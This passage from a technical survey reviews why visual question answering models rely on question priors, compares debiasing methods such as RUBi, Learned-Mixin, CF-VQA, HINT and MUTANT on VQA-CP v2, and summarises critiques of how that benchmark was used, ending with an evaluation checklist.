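Shared training data is the explanation with the best experimental support. Kervadec and colleagues trained UpDn on GQA's balanced training set and on similar-sized portions of the original unbalanced set. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 60.7% with balanced data and 59.8% with unbalanced data. Training on balanced data gave higher accuracy on rare answers (45.4% vs. 41.9%) and on the rarest answers (24.6% vs. 18.3%). The architecture was the same, so the difference in errors came from the data.

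This shows that data can push one model toward common answers, but not how much of the overlap between two architectures comes from training on the same data. To measure that, researchers would need to train the same pair of architectures on the same dataset and then on different ones, and compare the kappas.

Research on image classification also suggests, though less directly, that shared errors come from training data. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared sixteen convolutional networks, all trained on ImageNet. The highest kappa, 0.79, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which belong to different families and differ greatly in depth. In another of their experiments, people had an average kappa of only 0.33 with each other. Classification involves no question, so networks can evidently share errors without any language prior.

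A shared training objective could plausibly cause VQA model families to make the same errors, since it rewards all of them for learning P(A|Q), but this doesn't establish that they do. In image classification, models can make similar errors without a common objective. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 models and found that most made similar errors. This held even between networks trained to predict labels and networks trained by comparing images without labels.

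Another explanation is that patterns in questions are easier to learn than patterns in images. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues suggested that models tend to rely on the prior when the learning problem is difficult, but they offered this as an impression. They also suggested that the CNN+LSTM's performance dropped the most on VQA-CP because its visual processing was the weakest.

Kervadec and colleagues tested part of this idea. They trained a small transformer on GQA's own annotations of the objects in each image, so it didn't have to recognize the objects itself. Neither its accuracy nor its tendency to replace rare answers with common ones depended much on how rare the answer was. Imperfect vision therefore seems to be a large part of why the other models fall back on common answers. The result is also evidence against the objection that rare answers are simply harder to reason about. But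 they tested only one architecture and didn't track whether models learn from questions sooner than from images.

The families may also make the same mistakes because they share components. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues suspected that NMN loses accuracy on VQA-CP because of its question LSTM. This remains a conjecture, which could be tested by training NMN with and without the LSTM and comparing the errors on VQA-CP.

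Shared image features could also lead models to make the same mistakes. UpDn, BLOCK and ViLBERT all rely on an object detector, so its errors would affect all three. SAN uses a grid of image regions instead, yet its accuracy falls about as much on VQA-CE. This shows that accuracy can fall that far without a detector, but the detector might still determine which questions the other three get wrong.

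For VLMs, the evidence that shared components lead to shared errors is only correlational. The Llama pair gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions both missed, presumably because the vision model was built from a closely related language model. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, found that VLMs from different families tend to ignore the image on the same questions, and attributed this to similar pretraining of their image encoders. Zhang did not vary the pretraining, so the questions themselves could equally be the cause.

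## Training a model not to rely on the question alone

Ordinary training rewards every model family for learning P(A|Q). Between 2018 and 2021, researchers tried to weaken that reward by changing the model's architecture, training loss or training data. They mostly used UpDn, which is small enough to retrain many times, and measured success on VQA-CP v2. Researchers working on VLMs have since used other methods.

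### Separating recognition from the choice of answer

GVQA (Grounded VQA) is the model that Agrawal and colleagues presented together with VQA-CP. It builds on SAN, but uses separate networks to recognize what is in the image and to work out what kind of answer would make sense. For "What color is the dog?", it does the following:

1. A classifier decides whether this is a yes/no question.
2. A simple rule removes the question type, "What color is". SAN's attention mechanism uses the remaining words to find the dog, and about 2,000 small classifiers decide which concepts apply there, such as "black", "dog" and "furry".
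3. Another network receives the full question but no image. It predicts which of 50 clusters the answer belongs to, in this case colors.
4. A final network combines these outputs and answers "black", the recognized concept that is a color.

The part of the model that processes the image never receives the question type, so it can't easily memorize the usual answer for each type. The model handles yes/no questions differently. For "Is the person wearing shorts?", a rule extracts the word "shorts", and the model checks whether shorts are among the concepts it recognized in the image.

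GVQA raised SAN's score on VQA-CP v2 from 25.0% to 31.3%. Nearly all of the gain came from yes/no questions, where the score rose from 38.4% to 58.0%. The score rose by only 0.4 points on questions other than yes/no and number questions.

Agrawal and colleagues also replaced parts of GVQA one at a time on VQA-CP v1, where the full model scores 39.2%. Replacing the rule that extracts words like "shorts" with an LSTM lowered accuracy to 27.3%, about the same as SAN's. Replacing the network that predicts the answer cluster with an LSTM left accuracy almost unchanged at 39.4%. Checking yes/no questions against the image therefore mattered far more than predicting the type of answer. The clusters are still useful because they let a developer see which step caused a mistake.

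GVQA needs several separately trained parts and is hard to adapt to other models. Most later methods kept an existing model's architecture and changed how the model was trained.

### Making the question uninformative

A blind baseline measures how much the question reveals about the answer, so it can also serve as a training signal. Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, attached a question-only classifier to the part of a VQA model that encodes the question. The classifier learns to predict the answer from the encoded question, while the encoder learns to make this prediction fail. With θ for the parameters of the VQA model and φ for those of the classifier, the training problem is

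min over θ, max over φ: L_VQA(θ) − λ L_Q(θ, φ).

L_VQA is the VQA model's usual loss, and L_Q is the classifier's loss. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce L_Q and the encoder to increase it, and λ sets the strength of this conflict.

If λ is too large, the encoder discards even the information that "What color" calls for a color. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards a large difference in uncertainty,

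H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V),

which they estimated from the outputs of the classifier and the full model. The answer should be hard to predict from the question and much easier once the model also has the image.

With both terms, SAN's score on VQA-CP v2 rose from 25.0% to 33.3%. UpDn gained much less, from 39.7% to 41.2%. Its score on yes/no questions rose by 23 points, but its score on "other" questions fell by almost 11.

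Grand and Belinkov (2019), in *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering*, found larger side effects with another implementation of UpDn. The method made training unstable and lowered the VQA-CP v2 score from 38.8% to 36.3%. When they introduced it gradually, the score rose to 42.3%, but accuracy on VQA v2 fell from 63.3% to 51.9%, whereas Ramakrishnan and colleagues had lost less than a point. Grand and Belinkov suspected that differences in implementation explained the discrepancy. They also found that their models often ignored important words in the question, which is a natural risk of training an encoder to hide information.

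### Changing how much each example counts

Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, used a question-only branch to adjust the loss on each example instead. The branch gives every answer a value between 0 and 1, and the method multiplies the main model's scores by these values:

new score(a) = s(a) × σ(m(a)).

Here s(a) is the main model's score for answer a, m(a) is the branch's output, and σ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

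In the paper's example, most bananas in the training data are yellow. For a yellow banana, the question-only branch raises the probability of "yellow" from 0.80 to 0.94. This lowers the loss from 0.22 to 0.06, so the model learns less from the example. For a green banana, the branch favors the wrong answer and raises the loss from 0.69 to 1.20. After training, the main model is used without the branch.

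RUBi raised the VQA-CP v2 score of Cadene and colleagues' base model, a simplified version of a network called MuRel, from 38.5% to 47.1%. It also raised SAN's score from 25.0% to 37.6% and UpDn's from 39.7% to 44.2%. Cadene and colleagues tried simply sampling the training questions so that all answers within a question type were equally common. This raised the base model's score to 42.1%, a gain about two-fifths as large as RUBi's.

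### Multiplying the probabilities

In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) combined the two models' probabilities directly. They first trained a simple model that receives only the question type. They then trained the main model on the product of the two predictions, an arrangement called a product of experts:

p̂(a) ∝ p(a) × b(a),

where p is the main model's probability and b is the simple model's. During training, only the main model changes. At test time, it answers alone.

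To see the effect, suppose a question has two possible answers, "white" and "black". The main model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the question-only model gives "white" 0.9. The combined probability of "white" is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

If the correct answer is "white", the loss is −ln 0.9, or 0.11. If it is "black", the loss is −ln 0.1, or 2.30. Without the question-only model, the loss would be 0.69 in both cases. The main model therefore learns much more from each "black" example than from each "white" one.

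Each correction is proportional to the probability the combined model gave to wrong answers, which is 0.1 for a white object and 0.9 for a black one. If nine in ten training answers are "white", nine weak corrections toward "white" balance one strong correction toward "black". Training then doesn't push the main model toward "white" unless the image supports it.

The same result follows from Bayes' rule. If the question-only model supplies P(A|Q) exactly, the main model has to learn only P(V|A,Q), the evidence from the image. Using the main model alone at test time ignores the prior, with the same trade-off as in the plates example.

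In practice, the plain product raised UpDn's VQA-CP v2 score only from 39.2% to 39.9%. An experiment on text suggests one possible reason. Clark and colleagues added a misleading cue to a three-way inference task, along with a marker that showed when the cue was unreliable. In those cases, the main model learned to cancel the cue's effect in its own output. Used alone, it then gave the cue's answer a probability of only 22.5%, instead of the correct one-third.

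Their solution, called Learned-Mixin, lets the main model decide how far to trust the question-only model on each example x:

p̂(a) ∝ p(a) × b(a)^g(x).

When g(x) = 1, the result is the plain product, and when g(x) = 0, the question-only model has no effect. The learned value was 4.65 for "Is this a black bear?", where the usual answer, "no", was correct, but only 0.11 for a question about the color of a purple tennis court. This version scored 48.7% on VQA-CP v2.

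The main model can make Learned-Mixin ineffective by learning the prior itself and setting g(x) to zero. Clark and colleagues therefore penalized distributions proportional to b(a)^g(x) that were too even, which forces the question-only model to have some influence. The penalty raised the score to 52.1%. They chose its strength using the VQA-CP test set because no suitable validation set with changed priors was available.

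### Subtracting the effect of the question

RUBi and Learned-Mixin discard the question-only model after training. CF-VQA, the method introduced in *Counterfactual VQA*, keeps that model at test time to subtract its influence. The aim is to remove the preference for "yellow" when the question asks what color bananas are, but keep the preference for answers that are colors.

CF-VQA gives each answer three scores: z_q from the question, z_v from the image, and z_k from the two together. In the version with the highest VQA-CP v2 scores, it chooses the answer with the largest value of

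log σ(z_q + z_v + z_k) − log σ(z_q + 2c).

The first term is the total effect of the question and image. The second estimates what the question would contribute by itself, using the constant c in place of both missing scores. This constant is the same for every answer, and training sets it so that the two terms produce similarly sharp predictions. When the researchers let c vary freely between answers, one model's score on VQA-CP v2 dropped from 55.1% to 27.5%.

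For example, suppose a question about bananas gives "yellow" a z_q of 2 and "green" a z_q of 0. The image shows green bananas, so z_k is 0 for "yellow" and 1 for "green". Let z_v and c be 0.

| Answer | Total effect | Question alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yellow" | −0.13 | −0.13 | 0 |
| "green" | −0.31 | −0.69 | 0.38 |

The total effect favors "yellow", but the difference favors "green".

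The formula also does somewhat more than remove the prior. Since log σ can't exceed zero, the difference is at most 0.13 for "yellow", however clearly the image shows a yellow banana, and at most 0.69 for "green". The method can therefore favor answers that the question makes unlikely, which helps on VQA-CP because common training answers are often wrong in its test set.

On VQA-CP v2, CF-VQA raised the accuracy of UpDn from 39.7% to 53.6% and that of the base model used for RUBi from 38.5% to 55.1%. Much of the gain depends on the subtraction, since the same training with only z_k at test time gave 47.3% and 48.3%. Applying the subtraction to RUBi raised its accuracy from 47.1% to 54.7%.

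### Supervising which parts of the image matter

Other researchers tried to strengthen the image's influence instead of weakening the question's. *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) used records of where people look. The records came from an earlier study in which participants received a question and a blurred image, and sharpened parts of the image until they could answer. They cover about 6% of the VQA data.

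HINT ranks the regions of an image by their importance to people and by their importance to the model. It measures a region's importance to the model, α, by how much small changes in the region's features would change the score of the correct answer. The training loss is

L = Σ |α_r′ − α_r| + λ L_VQA,

where the sum covers every pair of regions in which the model ranks r′ above r but people rank r above r′. Training then adjusts the whole network to bring the rankings closer together.

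On VQA-CP v2, HINT raised UpDn from 39.5% to 46.7%. Using only a quarter of the human records still added about five points. However, training UpDn's attention weights to match the human records left the score at 39.4%. Selvaraju and colleagues explain that a model can attend to the right regions while its later layers don't use them. To check this, they hid regions one at a time and recorded how the answer's score changed. The attention weights had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with these changes, compared with 0.48 for the measure that HINT uses.

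HINT deals only with the correct answer, but the same region can also support a wrong one. *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2019) gives the example of a man eating a banana. UpDn answered "hot dog", which was more common in training, and the banana was the most influential object for both that answer and the correct one.

Their method identifies the object v* that most influences the correct answer a*, out of a set of likely candidates, and strengthens its influence. A further loss applies to wrong answers that the model ranks above the correct one:

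L_crit = Σ w(a) [S(a, v*) − S(a*, v*)].

S measures how sensitive an answer's probability is to the object. The weight w(a) is small for answers close in meaning to the correct one, such as "cattle" for "cow". In the original UpDn, 35.5% of test questions had a wrong answer that was more sensitive to the key object than the correct answer was. The method cut this to 19.6%.

Wu and Mooney tried three sources for the candidate objects. UpDn's score on VQA-CP v2 rose from 39.7% to 49.5% with people's written explanations of answers, to 49.2% with the same kind of human records that HINT uses, and to 48.5% with the objects named in the question and answer, which require no extra human labels. So most of the improvement didn't depend on people marking the relevant regions.

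### Adding examples with different answers

VQA v2 relied on workers to find images that needed a different answer, but later methods generated such examples automatically. Chen, Yan and colleagues introduced one of these methods, counterfactual samples synthesizing (CSS), in 2020. CSS masks the objects or words that matter most to the answer, so that the original answer should no longer follow.

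CSS scores 59.0% on VQA-CP v2, apparently when added to a model that already used Learned-Mixin with the extra penalty. If so, the fairer comparison is with that model's score of about 52%, a gain of roughly seven points. Comparison tables often list UpDn as the base model instead, which would make the gain about 19 points.

In *MUTANT*, Gokhale, Banerjee and colleagues (2020) created about 680,000 new training examples by editing both images and questions. They removed objects from photographs and filled the gaps with a generative network, which could change the answer to a counting question from "two" to "one". They also inverted the colors of objects. They edited questions by adding negations, replacing nouns or masking a word. For example, "Is the lady holding the baby?" became "Is the lady not holding the baby?", and the answer changed from "yes" to "no". When masking a word made the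 exact answer impossible to determine, the model had to give a category such as "color".

MUTANT also teaches the model which answers are valid for each type of question, including rare answers. The model learns to match its combined representation of the image and question to a vector for the meaning of the answer. An additional loss compares each original example with its edited version and requires the predicted answers to differ in meaning about as much as the correct ones do.

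| Model | Score on VQA-CP v2 (%) | With the new examples (%) | With the full method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 39.7 | 50.2 | 61.7 |
| LXMERT | 46.2 | 59.7 | 69.5 |

*Counterfactual VQA* objects that methods of this kind change the training prior, whereas VQA-CP is meant to test whether a model can learn from biased data without following the bias. Gokhale and colleagues point out that they used no information about the test answers. Both points are fair. Negating a question swaps "yes" and "no", so a question type that had only one of these answers in the original training data can have both after augmentation. MUTANT's score is therefore a poor measure of how well a model resists a skewed prior, but a developer who only wants a better model has no reason to avoid fixing the data.

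Combining methods doesn't always help. When Gokhale and colleagues added Learned-Mixin with its penalty to MUTANT, UpDn's accuracy fell to 55.4% and LXMERT's to 63.9%. They suggest that the added method removed useful links between questions and answers that the models had learned from MUTANT's new examples.

### Choosing among the methods

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to each method's base model. The last column gives results for models trained and tested on VQA v2. The figures for Learned-Mixin and Self-Critical Reasoning come from the comparison in *Counterfactual VQA*, so some gains differ slightly from those above.

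| Method (base model) | VQA-CP v2: all | VQA-CP v2: yes/no | VQA-CP v2: other | VQA v2: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GVQA (SAN) | +6.3 | +19.6 | +0.4 | −3.8 |
| Adversarial, both terms (UpDn) | +1.4 | +23.2 | −10.6 | −0.7 |
| RUBi (simplified MuRel) | +8.7 | +25.8 | 0.0 | −1.9 |
| Learned-Mixin (UpDn) | +9.0 | +30.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Learned-Mixin with penalty (UpDn) | +12.3 | +30.3 | +0.9 | −7.1 |
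| CF-VQA (UpDn) | +13.8 | +48.9 | −1.1 | +0.1 |
| HINT (UpDn) | +7.2 | +22.1 | +2.9 | +0.5 |
| Self-Critical Reasoning, written explanations (UpDn) | +9.7 | +30.1 | +2.0 | −1.3 |
| MUTANT (UpDn) | +22.0 | +46.6 | +4.7 | −0.9 |
| MUTANT (LXMERT) | +23.3 | +50.3 | +2.3 | −3.9 |

Most of the improvement is on yes/no questions. They make up about 29% of the VQA-CP v2 test set, so CF-VQA's 49-point gain on them is enough to account for its entire overall gain. A developer whose users mostly ask what something is or what color it is should expect much smaller gains than those in the first column. Later studies also questioned whether the higher scores reflect better use of the image at all.

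The methods differ in what a developer has to know about the bias beforehand. Clark and colleagues' question-only model uses the question type, the same property that determines how VQA-CP divides its answers. RUBi and CF-VQA use the full question, so the developer only has to know that the shortcut comes from the wording. None of these question-only models would capture a shortcut that combines words and objects, as most of the rules behind VQA-CE do. HINT doesn't require a description of the bias, but it assumes that the image regions people consider relevant are a good guide for the model.

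The need for extra labels can be a larger obstacle. HINT needs human records for at least a small part of the data. MUTANT needs COCO's object outlines to remove objects from photographs, and rules for how each edit changes the answer. The methods that use a question-only model need no new labels, so they are easier to try on a new dataset.

The possible loss of accuracy on ordinary data is harder to judge. For Learned-Mixin with the penalty, *Counterfactual VQA* reports 56.4% on VQA v2, but *MUTANT* reports 61.6%, so the loss relative to UpDn is either seven points or two. The scores in the VQA v2 column also come from models retrained on VQA v2, where the prior is weaker, not from the models that achieved the gains on VQA-CP. Grand and Belinkov measured the loss more directly by holding back a tenth of the VQA-CP v2 training data. On these questions, whose answers follow the training prior,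 their adversarial method lowered accuracy from 67.8% to 56.9%, and it raised accuracy on the test set by only 3.5 points.

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how much the answers will differ from those in the training data once the model is in use. A validation set drawn from the training data will usually favor the weakest correction. To choose the correction's strength, a developer therefore needs some labeled questions from the setting where people will use the model.

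## Checking whether such training made the model use the image

Debiasing methods raised scores on VQA-CP v2 by as much as 23 points, mostly on yes/no questions. Such a gain could come from making better use of the image or from avoiding whatever answer was common in training. Two studies from 2020 found that much of the gain probably came from avoiding common answers.

### Three faults in how researchers used VQA-CP

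*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) criticized three common practices, including exploiting the way VQA-CP divides its questions between training and test sets. Within a question type, answers that are common in training tend to be rare in the test set, and vice versa. A method can therefore score higher by steering the model away from common training answers, whatever the image shows. Some methods even use the question types that define the split.

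Because VQA-CP has no official validation set, researchers also used test scores to decide how strong a correction should be and when to stop training. The test is meant to simulate a developer not knowing how the answers will change, and tuning on it reveals that information. Researchers can also end up exploiting the reversal unintentionally, since the settings that push hardest against the training prior may get the best scores.

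The remaining fault is measuring accuracy on ordinary data only after retraining on VQA v2. A method that discourages common answers has less effect on that more balanced dataset, so the retrained model's accuracy does not reveal the harm the method did to the model trained on VQA-CP. The practice has continued. *Eliminating the Language Bias for Visual Question Answering with fine-grained Causal Intervention* (2024) lists VQA-CP v2 test scores beside VQA v2 validation scores, and *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering* (2025) still describes VQA-CP as the main benchmark for bias in VQA.

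### How reversal alone earns a high score

Suppose the training answers for one yes/no question type are 900 "no" and 100 "yes", and the test set has the opposite proportions. (In VQA-CP, the 100 would presumably come from annotators who disagreed.) A program that ignores the image and draws answers from the training distribution says "yes" 10% of the time. Its expected accuracy on the test is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%.

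Now let the program draw each answer with a probability proportional to 1 divided by its training count. The odds of "yes" to "no" become 1/100 to 1/900, or 9:1, and the expected accuracy is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

Always giving the rarer training answer would score 90%.

On held-out training questions, where "no" is still right 90% of the time, the inverted program scores only 18%. A program that uses only the question type and answers "yes" with probability q scores 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) on the test and 0.1q + 0.9(1 − q) on the held-out questions. These scores always add up to 100%, so raising one lowers the other. To do well on both, a model must use the image or the rest of the question.

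### Baselines that are useless by design

Teney and colleagues built several baselines to test how well such tricks could perform. Two draw random answers, one from the training distribution for the question type and the other from its inverse. A third uses a trained UpDn model but always gives its second-ranked answer.

The last baseline adds a penalty to UpDn's training. It pairs each question with an image taken from another question, and penalizes the model for giving the original answer a high probability:

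L = L_VQA(Q, V) + λ p(correct answer | Q, random image).

This resembles published methods that discourage a model from answering from the question alone. The table compares the baselines with some of those methods. All figures are percentages, and the first four columns show results on the VQA-CP v2 test set. A dash means no score was available.

| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other | All | Held-out training questions | VQA v2, after retraining |
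|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 64.7 | 59.9 |
| GVQA | 58.0 | 13.7 | 22.1 | 31.3 | – | 48.2 |
| Adversarial (Ramakrishnan and colleagues) | 65.5 | 15.5 | 35.5 | 41.2 | – | 62.8 |
| RUBi | 68.7 | 20.3 | 43.2 | 47.1 | – | 61.2 |
| Learned-Mixin with penalty | 72.6 | 31.1 | 47.0 | 52.0 | – | 56.4 |
| Random answers | 25.9 | 9.3 | 2.6 | 10.4 | 37.6 | 32.0 |
| Random answers, inverted | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 31.8 | 24.4 | 27.5 |
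| UpDn, top answer ruled out | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 30.9 | 31.8 |
| UpDn, random-image penalty, λ = 5 | 75.1 | 24.3 | 46.0 | 51.2 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| UpDn, random-image penalty, λ = 12 | 83.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 | 55.4 | 54.2 | 57.2 |

Inverted random answers beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions. They fail on the other questions, which have too many possible answers to guess from. But a simple classifier can identify the type of answer a question needs with more than 99% accuracy, so a developer could use inverted random answers for yes/no and number questions and a trained model for the rest. Judging from the scores, a plain UpDn used this way would get about 57% overall, more than any published method in the table.

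Retraining hides the damage done by the random-image penalty. With λ = 12, UpDn loses 10.5 points on held-out questions from its own training data, but the retrained version loses only 2.7 points on VQA v2. Teney and colleagues deliberately picked the training epoch with the best test score, as is usual, so the baselines have the same unfair advantage as the methods they imitate.

The penalty may bring a small real benefit. When Teney and colleagues trained and tested only on "other" questions, λ = 4 raised accuracy on the VQA-CP v2 test from 46.0% to 48.0% but lowered it on held-out questions from 59.1% to 56.9%. The 2-point gain is much smaller than the 16.6-point gain in overall accuracy with λ = 12.

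### Giving visual supervision the wrong regions

HINT and Self-Critical Reasoning train a model to rely on the parts of the image that people consider relevant. If that is why they work, they should stop working when the regions are wrong. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) tested this by fine-tuning UpDn with relevant, irrelevant and random regions. The relevant regions came from human attention records for HINT and written explanations for Self-Critical Reasoning. The irrelevant regions came from replacing each importance score s with 1 − s, and the random regions came from random scores. The figures are averages over five runs on VQA-CP v2.

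| Method and regions | Test: all (%) | Test: yes/no (%) | Test: other (%) | Training set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 40.1 | 41.1 | 47.2 | 84.0 |
| HINT, relevant | 48.2 | 65.2 | 47.5 | 73.9 |
| HINT, irrelevant | 48.0 | 67.2 | 47.1 | 71.2 |
| HINT, random | 48.1 | 66.9 | 46.9 | 72.0 |
| Self-Critical Reasoning, relevant | 49.1 | 70.3 | 48.0 | 75.9 |
| Self-Critical Reasoning, irrelevant | 49.2 | 73.4 | 46.4 | 75.7 |
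| Self-Critical Reasoning, random | 49.1 | 74.7 | 45.1 | 70.0 |
| Zero-answer penalty | 48.9 | 69.8 | 47.8 | 78.0 |

The choice of regions made almost no difference to overall accuracy, even when the random scores changed in every epoch. The versions also tended to get the same questions right. HINT with relevant regions and HINT with random ones agreed on 91% of questions, compared with 84% for HINT and UpDn. The corresponding kappas, which correct for chance agreement, are roughly 0.82 and 0.67.

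Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularization, meaning that the extra loss keeps the model from fitting its training data too closely. In VQA-CP v2, "no" is more common than "yes" in the training set but less common in the test set. A model that fits the training data less closely answers "no" less often, which improves its test accuracy. The drop of 8 to 14 points in training accuracy supports this explanation.

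To test this directly, they devised a penalty that uses no regions. It trains the model toward the correct answer while also pushing the score of every answer, including the correct one, toward zero. Applying the penalty to a random 1% of the training data was enough to reach 48.9% accuracy.

The choice of questions could also explain the gain. Teney and colleagues noticed that the questions with human attention records happen to have answers distributed more like those in the test set. Fine-tuning on those questions might therefore raise the score whatever regions the model receives, and testing with random regions wouldn't rule this out. The zero-answer penalty produces a similar gain with randomly chosen questions, so the effect doesn't require this similarity in answers, although it may have contributed.

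Relevant regions may still help on some questions. With Self-Critical Reasoning, training with them scored 2.9 points higher than training with random regions on "other" questions, where guessing helps least. It scored 4.4 points lower on yes/no questions, so the differences cancel in the overall score. HINT also made the model somewhat more sensitive to the regions people had marked. The rank correlation between the model's sensitivity scores and the human scores was 0.10, up from 0.01 for UpDn. But the most influential region was among the three most relevant ones for only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of Self-Critical Reasoning's.

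Reich and Schultz (2024) object in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* that the features representing an image often lack the relevant information. If a detector has missed the dog, training the model to rely on the dog's region can't work as intended. They found that visual grounding methods can be much more effective when the evaluation corrects for this. Their result supports further work on visual supervision, but it doesn't change the explanation of the earlier gains, which random regions reproduced.

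### Debiased models on other tests

Testing without VQA-CP's reversal is a further check. Dancette and colleagues trained UpDn with seven debiasing methods on ordinary VQA v2 and tested them on VQA-CE, whose counterexamples are questions on which simple rules about words and objects fail. The table gives each method's change from plain UpDn in percentage points. The functional-entropy term is a regularizer that another group added to Learned-Mixin. Learning from Failure gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased model gets wrong.

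| Method | VQA-CP v2 | VQA v2: all | VQA-CE counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUBi | +4.5 | −1.6 | −1.7 |
| Learned-Mixin with functional-entropy term | +14.8 | −2.6 | −0.8 |
| Zero-answer penalty | +8.8 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| Learned-Mixin with penalty | +12.3 | −2.4 | +0.4 |
| Learning from Failure | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| CSS | +19.2 | −10.0 | +0.5 |
| Random-image penalty | +15.6 | −0.2 | +0.5 |

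Three methods did worse than UpDn on the counterexamples, and the other four gained half a point or less. Two of those four did worse than UpDn in other versions of the test. CSS lost half a point when Dancette and colleagues used COCO's object labels, and the random-image penalty lost 0.6 on VQA v1. Learning from Failure and Learned-Mixin with its penalty gained on the counterexamples in all three versions of the test, by about a point at most. But Learned-Mixin lost two to three points of overall accuracy each time. Learning from Failure lost no overall accuracy, but it is the only method that did not improve accuracy on VQA-CP v2.

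VQA-CE is a somewhat unfair test of these methods, since most of them target biases in the question alone. GQA-OOD is closer to what they were designed for, since it compares common and rare answers within narrow groups of questions. Kervadec and colleagues found that accuracy on rare answers fell from 42.1% for UpDn to 35.7% with RUBi, 32.2% with Learned-Mixin and 30.8% with the plain product of experts. Accuracy on common answers fell even more, so the gap narrowed. The methods weakened the model's preference for common answers without making it better at recognizing rare ones.

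*Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2022) extended this approach to nine test sets, each targeting a different shortcut, such as the question type, a keyword, an object or a combination of these. Learned-Mixin with its penalty scored higher than UpDn on three of the nine, by less than a point each time, and up to 3.2 points lower on the others. On ordinary test questions, it scored 8.3 points lower than UpDn.

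Si and colleagues' results also depended on which data they used to choose the models. SSL, a method that uses an auxiliary task to balance the training data, beat UpDn by 0.2 points on average when they chose the models on the test sets, but did 1.2 points worse when they chose them on ordinary validation data.

### The case for the methods

Some methods keep an advantage under fairer conditions. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, trained LXMERT together with a smaller model that absorbs simple patterns and is left out at test time. They held back 40,000 training questions to measure ordinary accuracy and set aside 40,000 test questions for tuning. LXMERT's accuracy rose from 57.7% to 68.4% on the remaining test questions and fell from 77.0% to 74.0% on the held-back training questions. Inverting the prior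 could hardly raise accuracy so much on the first set while lowering it so little on the second. But the tuning questions had the same reversed answers as the test questions, which Clark and colleagues acknowledge is not ideal. They tried to limit the problem by using a single setting for all their datasets, including ones with no questions or no images.

Niu and Zhang (2021), in *Introspective Distillation for Robust Question Answering*, trained a new model on a mixture of an existing debiased model's outputs and the correct answers. When the existing model was Learned-Mixin with its penalty, accuracy rose from 58.4% to 63.7% on held-out VQA-CP v2 training questions and fell only from 52.0% to 51.3% on the test set.

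The yes/no scores can be compared with guessing. In the example above, a program that knew only the question type had two accuracies that added up to 100. On the real data, the two accuracies for inverted random answers add up to 139, probably because the held-out questions include types whose answers aren't reversed and because the VQA metric gives partial credit. Learned-Mixin with its penalty totals 140, hardly better than guessing. The version by Niu and Zhang totals 149, so it seems to have learned something beyond the reversal. The two studies held out different questions, so a difference of a point or two isn't meaningful.

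Some methods also improve accuracy on "other" questions, which are hard to answer correctly by guessing. Teney and colleagues list one that trains on pairs of examples with different answers and gains 1.4 points on both held-out and test questions. Another, called unshuffling, gains 4.7 points on test questions but loses 0.8 on held-out ones. Its developers tuned it on held-out training data. Teney helped develop both methods, but the gains are modest enough to be believable.

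Debiasing methods appear less effective when they are all tuned by the same procedure. *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2021) compared seven general debiasing methods on GQA by their average accuracy across groups of questions. Ordinary training scored 44.8%. All five methods that need labels for the bias did worse, including a version of RUBi that scored 24.1%. The two that don't need labels scored 45.1% and 46.9%, though each figure comes from a single run.

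Correcting one known bias may still help, even if other shortcuts remain, when a developer knows that the usual answers to certain question types will be different in use than in the training data. High scores on VQA-CP are reasonable evidence that a method can make this correction, but they don't show that the model makes better use of the image.

### A checklist for new methods

1. Choose settings on held-out data, never on the test set. Held-out training questions are the strictest choice because they reveal nothing about how the answers will change. The baseline should get as much tuning as the new method.
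2. Measure accuracy on ordinary and shifted questions with the same trained model. For VQA-CP, Teney and colleagues recommend holding out 8,000 training questions. If strengthening the correction raises one score and lowers the other by a similar amount, the model has probably only traded one prior for another.
3. Report yes/no, number and "other" questions separately, next to the scores of inverted random answers. A gain on "other" questions is the most informative, since a model is unlikely to get it by guessing.
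4. If the method tells the model where to look, repeat the training with random regions and keep everything else the same. Only the difference between the two versions can come from the regions. It should be calculated for each kind of question, because opposite effects can cancel in the total.
5. Run a second test with a different bias, without retuning. VQA-CE and GQA-OOD both work with models trained on ordinary data. In text-only question answering, *Think Twice* (2023) found that two debiasing methods both worked best on the bias used for tuning, often by a large margin.

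## Testing large pretrained models with the image removed

Researchers can remove the image from a VLM's input even when they don't know what data the model was trained on. They ask the model a benchmark's questions twice, once with the images and once without, and compare the scores. The score without images is the model's image-removed accuracy.

The blind baselines of 2015 and 2016 were trained on each dataset's own questions and answers. A VLM is usually tested without further training, so its blind score depends on what it learned earlier, which can range from general knowledge to the test questions themselves.

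### What replaces the image

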